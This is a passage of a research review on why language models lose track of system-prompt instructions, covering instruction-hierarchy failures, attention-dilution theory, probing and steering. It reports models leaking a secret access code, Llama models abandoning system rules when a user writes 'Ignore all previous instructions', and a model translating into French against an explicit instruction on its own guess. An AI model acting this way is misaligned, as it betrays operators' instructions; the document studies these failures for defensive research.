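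It did not remove the problem. In one USA/EU trial with eight scripted replies, Hermes-4 noted that the earlier answers were mistakes, wrote that every answer from then on should be "USA", and answered "EU". In another trial, the instruction was to translate into Russian, but 43 scripted replies had used French. The model reasoned that the user had probably made a mistake in the instruction, and it translated into French. Camassa and Shiller do not report how often either kind of failure occurred.

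### Three stages at which a model can fail

The USA/EU trace settles on the right answer and the translation trace on the wrong one, although both replies break the instruction. Kariyappa and Suh (2026), in *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks*, used this difference to classify failures when instructions come from sources of different rank. Developers commonly want the system prompt to outrank the user. OpenAI's 2024 Model Spec, a document on how its models should behave, states such a rule for conflicts between developers and users, as *Control Illusion* (2025) notes. Kariyappa and Suh assign each failure to the earliest stage that went wrong:

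- **Identification:** the trace omits or misstates a relevant instruction.
- **Resolution:** the trace includes the instructions but gives priority to the wrong one.
- **Realization:** the trace resolves the conflict correctly, but the reply still breaks the higher-ranking instruction.

In one realization failure, the system prompt contained the secret access code "noragrets" and an instruction never to include it in a reply. The user asked for pseudocode describing the system prompt. The model noted in its trace that the access code must not appear, but then included it in the pseudocode.

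Kariyappa and Suh tested Gemma-4-31B, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Claude Sonnet 4.6 with zero, four or eight ordinary exchanges between the system prompt and the conflicting request. At each length, they used 541 conflicts over rules such as word counts and 1,860 over safety, such as attempts to extract a secret. Another language model read the traces of the tested models' failures and judged which stage had gone wrong.

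Failures generally became more common as conversations got longer, but the most common type varied. On formatting rules, Qwen mostly failed at resolution when the two messages were adjacent and at identification when other exchanges came between them. Gemma also shifted towards identification failures, though it failed less often overall. In the safety conflicts, Gemma rarely failed, Qwen failed mainly at resolution, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed mainly at realization.

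Kariyappa and Suh define a missed conflict as a resolution failure, but their scoring procedure counts it as an identification failure. Some of the apparent rise in forgotten instructions may therefore come from traces in which the model mentions both instructions but doesn't notice that they conflict. The traces are also only text that the model produced, and Kariyappa and Suh treat them as evidence about the failure rather than an infallible record of the computation.

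Their simpler test gives stronger evidence of fading. The system prompt told Gemma-4-31B to respond only in English, and the last user message asked it to rewrite its previous reply in French. The model kept to English in 61.7% of trials with one ordinary exchange in between, and in none with eight. The request for French was the same in both cases, so a stronger competing command can't explain the drop. When a separate prompt asked whether the last message conflicted with a higher-ranking instruction, the model almost always answered correctly, so it could still find the instruction.

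In ordinary exchanges, the assistant typically does what the user asks, so using eight of them as filler gives the model eight examples of obeying the user. The decline could therefore come from the instruction losing influence, from these examples, or from both. Filler without user requests would help separate the two causes.

Kariyappa and Suh also tried having the model check for conflicts before it replied. When it found one, they added a warning after the user's message and let the model answer again. This should fix failures of identification and resolution, but not necessarily of realization, since nothing checks the new reply. Failures on formatting rules fell sharply, and more of the remaining failures were in realization, as expected from the three-stage account.

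### When the conflict is between two whole tasks

Realization failures were much more common in *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (Chen, Kariyappa and colleagues, 2026), where each conflict sets one complete task against another. For example, the system message tells the model to put the user's message inside XML tags, while the user's message tells it to swap upper and lower case in the system message. The correct reply is the user's message, unchanged, inside the tags. Chen and colleagues built 9,544 such pairs from 99 text operations. Six models produced exactly the right output in 9.7% to 55.0% of cases.

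Realization was the largest category for eight of the nine models whose failures they classified, accounting for 69.1% to 98.2% of each model's failures. Gemma4-12B was the exception, with 53.9% identification, 6.2% resolution and 39.9% realization. Resolution did not exceed 12.4% for any model.

Chen and colleagues describe the classification behind these percentages as covering replies that matched neither task's correct output. Most realization failures were therefore incorrect attempts at the right task, not cases where the model recognised the system's task and then obeyed the user. This suggests limited skill at exact text processing more than a competing influence.

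The number of cases supports this reading. Gemma4-12B's success rate of 42.3% implies about 5,500 failures, of which Chen and colleagues classified 3,272. If the remaining failures, roughly 2,200, matched the user's task exactly, Gemma followed the rival instruction in about 23% of all trials. For Qwen3.6-27B, the same calculation leaves almost no unclassified failures.

Training on these conflicts improved text processing and also raised Qwen3.5-9B's average score for resisting conflicts on four other benchmarks by 34.3 points. The score is performance with a conflict divided by performance without one, so general improvement on the tasks would not by itself raise it.

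### Position, role and label

A system prompt comes before the user's request, arrives in a special type of message, and its wording may identify it as the operator's policy. *Position, Role or Label?* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) varied these cues separately while keeping the text of the instructions fixed. Agents running the language model Claude Opus 5 wrote the study's 1,080 scenarios, and the researchers reviewed them. Each scenario contains incompatible instructions from up to five sources: two lines in the system message, a user, the result of a tool call and a note saved from an earlier session. In one scenario, each source specifies a different capitalisation style for the field names in the model's output, and Qwen3-8B used the style from the tool result.

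The study tested 14 open-weight models, most of them both with and without reasoning. The table gives the range within each family, counting only replies that followed one of the conflicting instructions.

| Outcome | Qwen 3 | Qwen 3.5 | gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|---|
| First of two lines in the same message wins | 72–90% | 80–95% | 75–76% |
| Later of two lines in separate messages wins | 69–89% | 60–81% | 51–58% |
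| System line, sent first, beats a later line | 6–17% | 12–42% | 63–76% |

The middle row covers conflicts among the user, tool and memory sources. When both instructions were in one message, every model usually followed the first. When they were in separate messages, Qwen 3 mostly followed the later one, while gpt-oss mostly followed the system line (technically a developer message in its format). OpenAI trained gpt-oss to rank sources this way, which may explain the difference, but the two families also use different chat formats. The gpt-oss models also often took no action. If every usable reply is counted, the system line's share drops from 63% to 35% for the smaller gpt-oss model and from 76% to 51% for the larger one.

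To separate the effect of a message's role from that of its label, Laddha and colleagues sent the operator's line first, either as a real system message or as a user message with the same text and the same label naming it as operator policy. When the task was to call a tool or write a file, models followed the line less often when it was a real system message, by 6 to 49 percentage points in every model and reasoning setting. The drop may come from the tool descriptions rather than the role itself, because the chat formats place those descriptions in the system message too, and the operator's line sits among them. The drop did not appear in formatting tasks, which involve no such tools.

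No single cue, including distance from the reply, explains which line a model follows. When two competing lines appeared in the same message, almost equally far from the reply, models usually followed the first. Moving the policy after the competing line raised Qwen 3's rate of following the policy by 20 to 48 points, but the policy still prevailed in most conflicts in only three of ten settings. A keyword search found that at most 2.92% of replies that took a side mentioned the conflict or hedged, so a user would seldom learn of it from the reply.

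### Which instructions reasoning helps and harms

Reasoning had mixed effects on these conflicts. When each instruction carried a priority number, reasoning raised Qwen3.5-122B-A10B's adherence to the ranking from 76% to 95%. Without the numbers, reasoning increased adherence to the system line at four of five Qwen 3 sizes but reduced it at five of seven Qwen 3.5 sizes. Only two of those five declines held up when Laddha and colleagues split the scenarios in half.

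The effect also depends on what the instruction requires, even when nothing competes with it. Senthil Kumar (2026), in *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts*, tested five Qwen3 models on IFEval, a set of 541 prompts with rules that a program can check, such as "no commas". With reasoning switched on, the share of prompts on which a model followed every rule fell by only 0.6 to 3.5 percentage points, but 10% to 20% of prompts switched between success and failure.

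Senthil Kumar grouped the rules by whether reasoning helped or hurt. Reasoning raised success rates by 5.3 points on "planning" rules, such as those setting a total word count or the first word of a particular paragraph, which require the model to keep track of the whole reply. It lowered them by 8.5 points on "precision" rules, such as writing only in capitals or ending with an exact phrase, which a single wrong token breaks.

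The Qwen3 results were used to sort the rules into planning and precision groups, so the groups were bound to differ in Qwen3. Four Hunyuan models that were not used in the sorting provide better evidence. In these models, reasoning improved performance on planning rules by 11 to 20 points and reduced it on precision rules by 5 to 10. Reply length explains much of the harm in Qwen3. Among pairs of replies with similar lengths, the loss on precision rules shrank to about two points, though this comparison excludes the cases where reasoning changed the length most.

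Senthil Kumar used activation patching on cases where reasoning had changed the outcome. He took activations from the successful run's processing of the prompt, copied them into the failed run one layer and component type at a time, and generated the reply again. At least one patch restored success in 52% of the precision failures and 31% of the planning failures. Attention and MLP patches worked about equally well. He suggests that the benefit to planning rules depends more on computation during the reasoning, which patches to the prompt cannot transfer.

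In the cases that at least one patch could repair, more than three-quarters of all the patches worked, regardless of where he applied them, so the results do not identify a particular pathway. The relevant information may be spread through the network, or these may have been borderline failures that almost any disturbance could reverse. Patching in activations from an unrelated prompt would help distinguish between these explanations.

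## Mathematical accounts of why an instruction loses influence

*Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proposed an early version of the fading hypothesis, called attention decay. The paper studied Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, two 2023 models that newer ones have long since replaced.

Li and colleagues had two copies of the same model talk to each other for eight rounds, each with its own system prompt. One copy might be told to reply in French and the other to sound joyful. To test the first copy in a given round, they replaced the second copy's latest message with a preset question, such as what it does in London as a tourist, and scored the new answer with a short program. For the French instruction, the score was a language detector's confidence that the answer was in French. They averaged the scores over 200 conversations,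 with pairs of instructions drawn at random from a set of 100.

The 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model gradually stopped following its instruction. GPT-3.5 followed its instruction better but still lost 10%. The Llama model began to adopt its partner's instruction, as competition would predict, because the partner's messages are examples of the other behaviour. Li and colleagues then removed the partner's system prompt and concluded that the prompt had not caused the drift. However, the partner still wrote like an ordinary chatbot, and ordinary English messages favour a reply in English. Li and colleagues report no statistical test of whether removing the prompt reduced the drift.

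### Attention within and between turns

To look for a cause, Li and colleagues tracked π, the share of each new token's attention that goes to the system prompt, in 12 conversations with a smaller Llama 2 model. In the attention head they show, π stayed roughly flat while the model wrote a reply and dropped sharply between replies. They point out that this contradicts the simplest version of their idea, in which attention spreads evenly over all earlier tokens and π falls smoothly regardless of turn boundaries.

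Li and colleagues give a geometric explanation. They prove that in a simplified transformer without MLPs or normalisation, and under an assumption about the attention heads, the vectors of generated tokens stay close to the range of directions covered by the prompt's vectors. A user's message brings in new directions. The theorem concerns directions, not attention weights, so it matches the measured pattern only by analogy. They also prove that random user tokens eventually cover every direction, but the proof requires at least four tokens per dimension. For the larger model, with 8,192 dimensions, that is 32,768 tokens, eight times Llama 2's context window.

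If the model pays too little attention to the prompt, an obvious remedy is to make it pay more. Li and colleagues' method, split-softmax, does this in every attention head while the model runs:

new weight of a system-prompt token = old weight × π^k / π

new weight of any other token = old weight × (1 − π^k) / (1 − π)

The exponent k lies between 0 and 1, and smaller values give a stronger effect. If the prompt receives 4% of the attention and k is 0.5, the prompt's share rises to the square root of 0.04, or 20%, and the share of everything else falls from 96% to 80%. The proportions within the prompt and within everything else stay the same.

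The intervention reduces the model's general ability. Li and colleagues measured this by asking the model questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects, in the middle of a conversation. Accuracy fell as the intervention grew stronger. At an equal loss of accuracy, split-softmax kept the model to its instruction at least as well as the two alternatives they tried. One alternative, repeating the system prompt before the user's messages, worked better than split-softmax late in the conversation but worse early on, and it used up much of the context.

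Li and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements show only that attention decay and drift occur together. The success of split-softmax doesn't establish that the decay causes the drift, because the method also reduces attention to the rest of the conversation. If a competing influence there were causing the drift, split-softmax would help by weakening it.

### The dilution lemma

*StateGate* (2026), which proposes a way to optimise agents' prompts, assumes that the chance of an agent acting on a statement never rises as the context grows and eventually approaches zero. For a prompt with several rules, it multiplies these chances together. If failures are independent, an agent that follows each of ten rules 95% of the time follows all ten only about 60% of the time. Because the model assumes that statements lose influence as the context grows, it cannot serve as evidence that they do.

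Xiang (2026), in *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, derives a form of fading from the architecture. (The name comes from physics, where a black hole retains only a few properties of the matter that formed it.) The first step, the dilution lemma, needs only the definition of attention. A head gives each visible token a score s, and softmax turns the scores into weights:

weight of token j = e^(s of token j) / sum of e^s over all n visible tokens

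If every score lies between −B and B, the numerator is at most e^B and each of the n terms in the denominator is at least e^−B. No single weight can then exceed e^2B / n. A prompt of P tokens followed by i more tokens therefore receives a limited share:

prompt's share ≤ P × e^2B / (P + i)

*Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (2024) had already proved that each weight shrinks in proportion to 1/n when the scores are bounded. When all the scores are equal, B is zero and the prompt's share after t later tokens is exactly P / (P + t), which falls approximately as 1/t when t is large. The table gives this share for a 200-token prompt, along with the upper limit when scores range from −1 to 1.

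| Tokens in context | Share under uniform attention | Upper limit, scores from −1 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20% | no limit (formula gives 148%) |
| 2,000 | 10% | 74% |
| 10,000 | 2% | 15% |
| 100,000 | 0.2% | 1.5% |

Trained models have a much wider range of scores, which lets a head pick out one relevant token among thousands. In the first three layers of Pythia-160m, a small research model, Xiang found a typical gap of 17 to 18 between a token's highest and lowest scores. With a gap of 17, the lemma places no limit on a 200-token prompt until the context reaches nearly five billion tokens. The lemma rules out a head that attends to the prompt equally well at every length, but it doesn't show that real conversations are long enough for this to matter.

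### From attention to the residual stream

Attention to the prompt is only one route by which the prompt can affect later tokens. A token soon after the prompt absorbs information from it, and later tokens can collect that information from there. Xiang calls this relay. To include it, the theorem compares two runs of a model that have different prompts but exactly the same text afterwards. Any remaining difference between their residual streams must come from the prompts. In a model with L layers, after t tokens of shared text,

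difference ≤ C × P × (L + ln t)^(L−1) / t

where C depends on the model. Relay contributes the logarithms, which grow too slowly to prevent the difference from eventually reaching zero.

The proof requires attention scores to be bounded, which follows from the normalisation that most current models apply before attention. It also requires that the vectors entering most normalisation steps not be close to zero in length, because rescaling a very short vector could magnify a small difference. Xiang checked this second condition on sample texts but did not prove it. The theorem does not cover models that attend only to a sliding window of recent text or models that scale up their attention scores as the context grows.

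The result is conditional on both runs having the same text after the prompt. In ordinary use, the prompt shapes that text. When Xiang let models write freely, a classifier given a short stretch of output after 512 tokens could still tell which of two languages the prompt had used. Its accuracy was 81% for one model and 84% for another, against 50% for guessing. It could no longer detect a changed detail or a paraphrase. A French prompt leads to French sentences, and those sentences keep the model writing French even after the prompt's direct influence has faded. By the same reasoning, an instruction that affects the text of every reply should outlast one that rarely applies, such as keeping a password secret, but Xiang did not test this.

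In trained models, the difference between the two runs shrank roughly as t^−α, with α between about 0.55 and 0.7 beyond the first layers. At α = 0.6, a tenfold increase in distance leaves about a quarter of the difference, while the 1/t law would leave a tenth. The difference shrank more slowly in untrained copies of the same models, because relay preserved more of the prompt. It shrank at about the same rate whether the two sentences were unrelated or differed by a single word. The theorem does not predict these rates. Xiang measured them in pretrained models of at most 1.5 billion parameters that had not been trained to follow instructions.

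In *Production and Perception in LLMs* (2026), Marklová, Milička and colleagues measured outputs instead of internal vectors. They calculated the probability of each token in a fixed text under differently framed prompts. As the shared text accumulated, the gap between the probabilities shrank roughly exponentially, from about 0.04 at the start towards 0.002, so here too the prompt mattered less for the next token.

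### Restoring the lost attention

Xiang next tried to cancel the dilution. The intervention adds a bonus to the attention score of every prompt token except the first:

bonus = strength × ln(tokens so far / P)

In the 200-token example, this at full strength multiplies a prompt token's weight before softmax normalisation by 5 at 1,000 tokens and by 50 at 10,000. A control gave the same bonus to an equally long passage immediately after the prompt. The table shows the results for layer 11 of trained Pythia-160m. A lower α means slower forgetting, and perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text.

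| Strength | α, bonus on prompt | α, control | Perplexity, bonus on prompt | Perplexity, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.65 | 0.65 | unchanged | unchanged |
| 0.5 | 0.48 | 0.63 | +2.6% | +1.3% |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.53 | +16.1% | +10.3% |

The control also slowed forgetting a little. Xiang attributes this to relay, since the tokens right after the prompt carry traces of the prompt. A version tuned separately for each head stopped the decay completely but raised perplexity by at least 140%.

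Xiang concludes that dilution is necessary for the forgetting in these networks. The comparison with the control shows that attention to the prompt preserves its influence. The comparison is weaker evidence that dilution is the only cause, because the full bonus does more than restore the lost attention. If attention were otherwise uniform, the bonus would give the 200-token prompt 56% of all attention at 1,000 tokens and 51% at 10,000, enough to hide many other causes of forgetting.

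Tests on models trained to follow instructions raise a similar doubt. When the system prompt told Qwen2.5-0.5B to answer only in French, a half-strength bonus raised the share of long answers entirely in French from 31% to 94%. Without a bonus, 78% of eight-turn conversations with the 1.5-billion-parameter version stayed in French throughout. Two bonuses that grew with length raised this to 84% and 91%, while constant bonuses of the same average size gave 84% and 88%. If progressive dilution were the whole problem, a bonus that grows with it should have a clear advantage, but with only 32 conversations per setting, the test could have missed one. In long single answers, the bonus also made the larger model start writing about the instruction itself more often.

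### Why attention weights can mislead

Heads in trained models often give a large weight to the first token or to punctuation, called attention sinks, even though little information comes from these tokens. Xiang found that attention to the prompt predicted how fast the prompt's influence faded, but only during a brief period early in training. Before that period, attention to the prompt did not capture the information travelling by relay. Afterwards, sinks inside the prompt drew much of the attention without carrying anything specific to the prompt's content.

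This weakens the evidence for attention decay. Li and colleagues' π adds up the weights on all system-prompt tokens, so it could drop because a sink loses weight while the words of the instruction keep theirs. It could also stay flat while those words lose weight, if a sink gains it. *Cognitive Fatigue in Autoregressive Transformers* (2026) describes attention to the prompt falling during a single generation, where Li and colleagues found a plateau, but it averages the last layer's weights and so has the same weakness. *HIPO* (2026), which trains models to prioritise system prompts, also measures attention to the system prompt and cautions that such weights do not strictly prove a cause.

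Xiang attributes the drift that Li and colleagues observed to dilution. But uniform dilution would continue during a reply, which is hard to reconcile with the plateau they found. A new message from another speaker seems to have an effect that its length alone doesn't explain.

*Drift No More?* (2025) questions whether the decline continues. In its experiments, which include simulated customer-service conversations, drift levelled off, and reminders of the goal lowered the level at which it settled. It may be hard to tell this plateau from dilution in a short conversation, because dilution also slows down. With attention spread evenly, a 200-token prompt's share falls only from 2.0% to 1.8% between 10,000 and 11,000 tokens.

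### Bayesian accounts of a changing plan

A model may also depart from an early plan because the text it has since written favours a different one. Yan, Zhu and Sanborn (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning*, describe this with Bayes' rule. Here a plan is a whole sequence of text that the model might go on to produce, and its probability is proportional to the product of two terms:

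probability of plan given prompt ∝ planning likelihood × prior

The planning likelihood measures how well the plan accounts for the prompt. The prior measures how common such a sequence is in that kind of task, based on what the model learned in training. Yan and colleagues argue that a prompt written by a person differs subtly from the model's own language, so many plans seem to fit it and the prior largely determines the first few tokens. As the model's own text joins the context, the likelihood gains influence and can overturn the model's first choice of plan.

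Suppose that plan A has a prior of 0.8 and plan B a prior of 0.2, while the prompt fits B twice as well. Multiplying each prior by its relative fit gives 0.8 for A and 0.4 for B, so A leads with a probability of 67%. If the model's later text makes the context fit B ten times as well, the products become 0.8 and 2.0, and B leads with 71%. A probe that read plan A from the early activations would have identified the plan correctly at that moment but mispredicted the later tokens.

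Yan and colleagues predict the opposite of drift, with the model starting out biased by its prior and then moving towards the instruction. Their account could explain a loss of instruction following only if the model's own text favoured some other response, a case their experiments did not examine.

In their first experiment, Yan and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B produce sequences of 60 guesses at people's heights, then used regression to predict later guesses from earlier activations. Predictions became much worse further ahead, but at a fixed distance of eight tokens they improved as the sequence grew, explaining nearly 80% of the variance for Llama and close to all of it for Qwen. Yan and colleagues interpret this improvement as the model settling on a plan. It could also happen if the model fell into a repetitive sequence, because later numbers would then be predictable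 from the current one. The paper reports how well the regressions fit but doesn't mention testing them on held-out sequences, and each regression for a single position had only 69 examples and thousands of inputs.

In the second experiment, Yan and colleagues gave the models 64 random numbers from a bell-shaped distribution and asked them to continue. The first new numbers were often too low, and later ones moved towards the true average. The models then continued from their own 64 numbers, which should have reduced the initial bias. Llama's first number changed significantly at five of the seven averages tested, moving closer to the true average in three cases (for instance, from −1.9 to 9.4 when the true average was 10) and further away in two. Qwen's first number did not change significantly at any average. The evidence that a model's own text corrects its plan is therefore mixed even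 for numbers, and Yan and colleagues did not test ordinary prose.

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, use the same rule in a form that describes competition directly. For a behaviour c and its alternative c′,

log odds of c = log prior odds of c + log (probability of the context under c / probability of the context under c′)

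Each example of c in the prompt adds evidence for c. The behaviour changes little at first, then switches quickly as the log odds pass zero. A test on Llama-3.1-8B used up to 128 examples of a persona answering yes-or-no questions. Across five personas, the equation's predictions for unseen settings had an average correlation of 0.98 with the model's actual probabilities. The equation has the same structure as a contest between logits, except that each further example counts for less than the one before. The close fit supports the equation as a description of the behaviour, but it does not show that the network has two separate pathways.

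### What would separate fading from competition

The equation also predicts that filler which is equally probable under both behaviours will leave the model's choice unchanged, because its probability ratio is one and the logarithm of one is zero. Dilution predicts that the same filler will weaken the instruction.

| Text added between the instruction and the question | Fading alone | Competition alone |
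|---|---|---|
| None | no change | no change |
| Neutral filler | decline | no change |
| Equally long text supporting a rival response | same decline as with filler | decline |

If fading and competition both operate, filler should cause some decline and rival text a larger one. A test therefore needs three conditions (no text, filler and rival text) with the same instruction and final question. The drop from no text to filler would measure fading, and the further drop from filler to rival text would measure competition. The filler and rival text must also have the same number of turns, because Li and colleagues saw attention drop between turns.

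None of these papers makes the full comparison. Li and colleagues came closest when they removed the partner's instruction, but the partner's new messages were neither neutral nor matched in length to the old ones. Bigelow and colleagues varied the number of examples without adding equal amounts of filler. Xiang compared coherent passages with the same kind of text in shuffled order, but neither version supported a rival response. In the deeper layers of trained models, the prompt faded more slowly when the sentences were shuffled. In the last layer of Pythia-1b, for example, shuffling lowered α from 0.60 to 0.48 for prompts that differed by one word. Length alone cannot explain that difference. Xiang suggests that coherent text gives the model more relevant material to attend to, which would be competition for attention rather than between responses.

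The agent and scripted-dialogue experiments each supply part of the missing test. Arike and colleagues used a repeated token as filler of matched length, although their random-string test shows that text without a rival goal can also disrupt an agent. Camassa and Shiller did not compare their scripted replies with a matching set of neutral ones.

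## Measurements of rival instructions and plans inside the model

If competition causes drift, an instruction that the model doesn't follow should still leave a trace in its activations, and so should a plan that it never carries out. Researchers look for these traces with probes and test them by steering or patching activations. The results can support three different claims, which are easy to confuse. Information is *readable* if a probe can recover it from the activations, even if the model doesn't use it. The model *uses* the information if altering it changes the response, even if nobody knows how to control it. A direction gives *control* over a behaviour if adding it reliably produces the response that the researcher intended.

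### How eight models treat the system message

*How Language Models Choose Sides* (Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 41 pairs of incompatible instructions, such as replying in English or in Spanish, or answering in JSON (a format for structured data) or in plain English. The researchers put one instruction in the system message and the other in the user's message, and ran each pair both ways round. A short program judged each reply. Models given only one of the instructions followed it at least 94% of the time, so the instructions were not too hard. When the two conflicted, the share of replies that followed the system message ranged from 10% to 96%.

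To isolate the effect of the system message, Balp-Straffon and colleagues also put both instructions in the user's message. They then calculated a score called the system authority delta:

delta = share following the system instruction − share following the first instruction when both are in the user's message

| Model | Delta | Regime |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | +0.45 | respects the hierarchy |
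| gpt-oss-20b | +0.20 | respects the hierarchy |
| Gemma-4-E4B | +0.19 | respects the hierarchy |
| Gemma-3-27B | +0.02 | no effect |
| Gemma-4-E2B | −0.03 | no effect |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.15 | against the hierarchy |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.26 | against the hierarchy |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.29 | against the hierarchy |

A model can have a negative score without giving system messages a low rank. Laddha and colleagues found that many models favour the first of two instructions within one message but the later one across separate messages. Moving an instruction into the system message also separates it from its rival, so the delta mixes the effect of the system role with the effect of separation. Gemma-3-27B's score has a simpler explanation, which is that its chat format has no system role and adds the system text to the user's message.

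When the user wrote "Ignore all previous instructions", the two Llama models' compliance with the system message fell to 2% or less. Compliance did not fall nearly as far in the three models that follow the instruction hierarchy.

### Reading which instruction will win

Balp-Straffon and colleagues then examined Llama-3.1-8B, the model that followed the system message least often. They recorded the residual stream at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything, and trained probes to predict which side the reply would take. They compared three ways of finding a direction that separates the two outcomes. One was the difference of averages that is common in steering. Another, the mass-mean direction, adjusts this difference for the ordinary variation in the activations:

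v = Σ⁻¹ × (average when the system wins − average when the user wins)

Here Σ is the covariance matrix, which measures how much the activations vary among replies with the same outcome. Multiplying by its inverse gives more weight to directions in which the activations vary little. The remaining method, logistic regression, learns a direction from labelled examples.

The mass-mean probe reached a balanced accuracy of 97%, logistic regression 92% and the difference of averages 81%. (Balanced accuracy averages the success rates on the two outcomes, so guessing gives 50%.) However, much of this accuracy can be achieved from the prompt alone. A classifier given only which conflict it was, how each side had phrased its demand and which instruction was in the system message reached 80%. Even this comparison probably overstates the probe's advantage, because the classifier adds up a separate effect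 for each of these facts. It therefore can't capture a model's tendency to write plain English rather than JSON regardless of which instruction is in the system message.

The best probes reached 95% on Qwen2.5-7B and 93% on gpt-oss-20b, but these figures are weaker evidence that the models decide in advance, because the Qwen result comes from the last token of the finished reply and the gpt-oss result from the reply's first token. The probes also transferred poorly. When Balp-Straffon and colleagues trained them on one category of conflict and tested them on another, accuracy averaged 50% for Qwen and 56% for gpt-oss, compared with 68% and 65% within a category. These models seem to carry separate signals for different kinds of instruction, with little evidence of a general signal for which instruction they will follow.

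A probe that predicts which of two conflicting instructions a model will follow cannot show that the other instruction is still active. If the model is about to obey the user over the system instruction, the probe's correct output is "user", whether or not the system instruction still has any influence.

Zeng (2025), in *Who is In Charge?*, measured something closer to competition in the same Llama model. For every attention head, Zeng calculated how much each instruction's tokens directly raised or lowered the score of the reply's first token, then summed the results. In 25.6% of conflicts between system and user instructions, the two pushed that score in opposite directions, as the competition hypothesis predicts.

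In the other three-quarters, they pushed in the same direction. This is weak evidence against competition, because the first token often fits both instructions. For example, "The" can begin a reply of four words or forty. The calculation also omits influence that reaches the last position through other tokens or through MLPs.

Where the instructions pushed in opposite directions, the system instruction was the one supporting the chosen token in only 10.9% of cases. Zeng ran a comparison in which both instructions came from the user, who presented one as the choice of over 90% of professionals and the other as a minority practice. There the majority's instruction supported the chosen token in 71.7% of the opposed cases. (Zeng's caption describes these as shares of all prompts, but the instructions were opposed in only 16.4% of the majority–minority prompts, so they must be shares of the opposed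 cases.)

### Steering towards the system instruction

Balp-Straffon and colleagues tested their directions on four of the conflicts: JSON or plain text, bulleted or numbered lists, past or present tense, and "Hello" or "Greetings" as the opening word. They added each direction at a chosen layer while Llama-3.1-8B generated its replies, producing 768 replies per setting. Strong steering can reduce the text to repetition that a simple checker still scores as a success. In one setting, 27.6% of replies counted as following the system message, yet 98.3% of all replies were repetitive loops. The main measure therefore includes only replies that passed a quality filter.

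| Direction | Share following the system message |
|---|---|
| No steering | 0.132 |
| Mass-mean direction | 0.156 |
| Probe for one conflict, strength 5 | 0.11–0.26 |
| Average of the four probes, strength 5 | 0.395 |
| Average of the four probes, strength 7 | 0.530 |

Logistic regression at layer 12 produced the four probes in the table, one for each conflict. The mass-mean direction separated the outcomes best at that layer, but adding it had almost none of the intended effect and caused refusals and repetition.

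An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a quantity x is 1.0 higher on average when the system wins, with a standard deviation of 10, while y is 0.1 higher, with a standard deviation of 0.1. Because y predicts wins much better, the mass-mean direction gives it 1,000 times as much weight as x. Adding this direction changes y but barely changes x, which is useless if the later layers respond to x.

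Averaging weighted each conflict equally. A probe trained on all four conflicts together pointed in nearly the same direction as the average but steered less well. Balp-Straffon and colleagues attribute the weaker steering to the conflicts with the largest difference between outcomes, which dominated this probe.

The results for individual conflicts are more informative than the overall rate. The list and opening-word conflicts both passed 0.65, whichever instruction was in the system message. The same vector must therefore have favoured "Hello" in some prompts and "Greetings" in others, which it could not have done by promoting a fixed word. This is the study's best evidence that the model can still retrieve a system instruction it would have disobeyed without steering.

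In the other two conflicts, steering worked only one way round. It raised compliance to 0.85 when the system message asked for plain English and the user asked for JSON, but had almost no effect when the instructions were swapped, even though the diagram that introduces the method shows a reply switching to JSON. For these conflicts, the vector may simply have favoured one kind of output. Tense was also hard to score. The checker looked mainly for past-tense verbs, so it accepted the future-tense reply "You will not be able to find any practical ways to save money" as present tense.

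The published rates imply that the filter removed more replies where steering worked best. Six of the eight combinations of conflict and order had rates above 0.65, including 0.97, 0.95, 0.85 and 0.67. The unweighted average of all eight is therefore at least 0.59, but the rate across all the replies that passed the filter was 0.530. Some of the replies that passed were also damaged. One began with "Hello", as the system message required, and continued "I can't engage in conversation" before briefly explaining photosynthesis.

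The causal evidence from Balp-Straffon and colleagues covers one model and four conflicts, and they tested the probes on the same conflicts they used to build them. They compared several probe-based directions but report no comparison with a random vector of equal size. The mass-mean direction's failure partly makes up for this, since it shows that not every vector works.

Zeng's steering experiment shows how a less carefully matched direction can go wrong. Llama-3.1-8B obeyed an instruction backed by a majority far more readily than one in the system message, so Zeng tried to transfer that obedience. The steering vector was the average activation on majority–minority prompts minus the average on system–user prompts, so it contained every difference between the two sets, including wording and layout. Balp-Straffon and colleagues instead compared two outcomes of the same kind of conflict.

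Zeng concludes that the vector strengthens instruction following regardless of role, because it did not favour the system message. In one test, the system message required the word "like" at least ten times and the user wanted it fewer than twice. At strength 8, the model used it 20 times. When the instructions were swapped, the model used it 339 times in a string of nonsense at the same strength, breaking the system instruction.

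The evidence for that conclusion is thin, because it rests on single prompts for a few tasks and a random vector sometimes had similar effects. A general push towards repetition would also explain the results for "like". In another test, the system message asked for fewer than five words about the capital of China, while the user asked for at least 30. The replies got shorter, but at strength 10 the model wrote the ungrammatical sentence "I is a fascinating city known at the West."

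### A rhyme with an alternative already in place

Active alternatives are easier to see in plans. In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues gave Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a couplet: "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". At the end of that line, before the model began the next, features for both "rabbit" and "habit" were active. (A feature here is much like an SAE latent.) The model normally continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "rabbit" features, it wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit". Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) recount the experiment in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*.

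The words before the rhyme changed too, so the model had been preparing for "rabbit" and not just choosing a rhyme at the last moment. The "habit" features were already active while the model was planning "rabbit", and the line ended in "habit" when the "rabbit" features weakened. Under the competition hypothesis, rival instructions follow the same sequence, but "rabbit" and "habit" both rhyme with "grab it", so neither breaks the request for a couplet. The model might also have generated "habit" anew after the "rabbit" features weakened. Suppressing the features for both words at once would help to settle this, because the line should then end in a third word if the existing "habit" features caused the switch.

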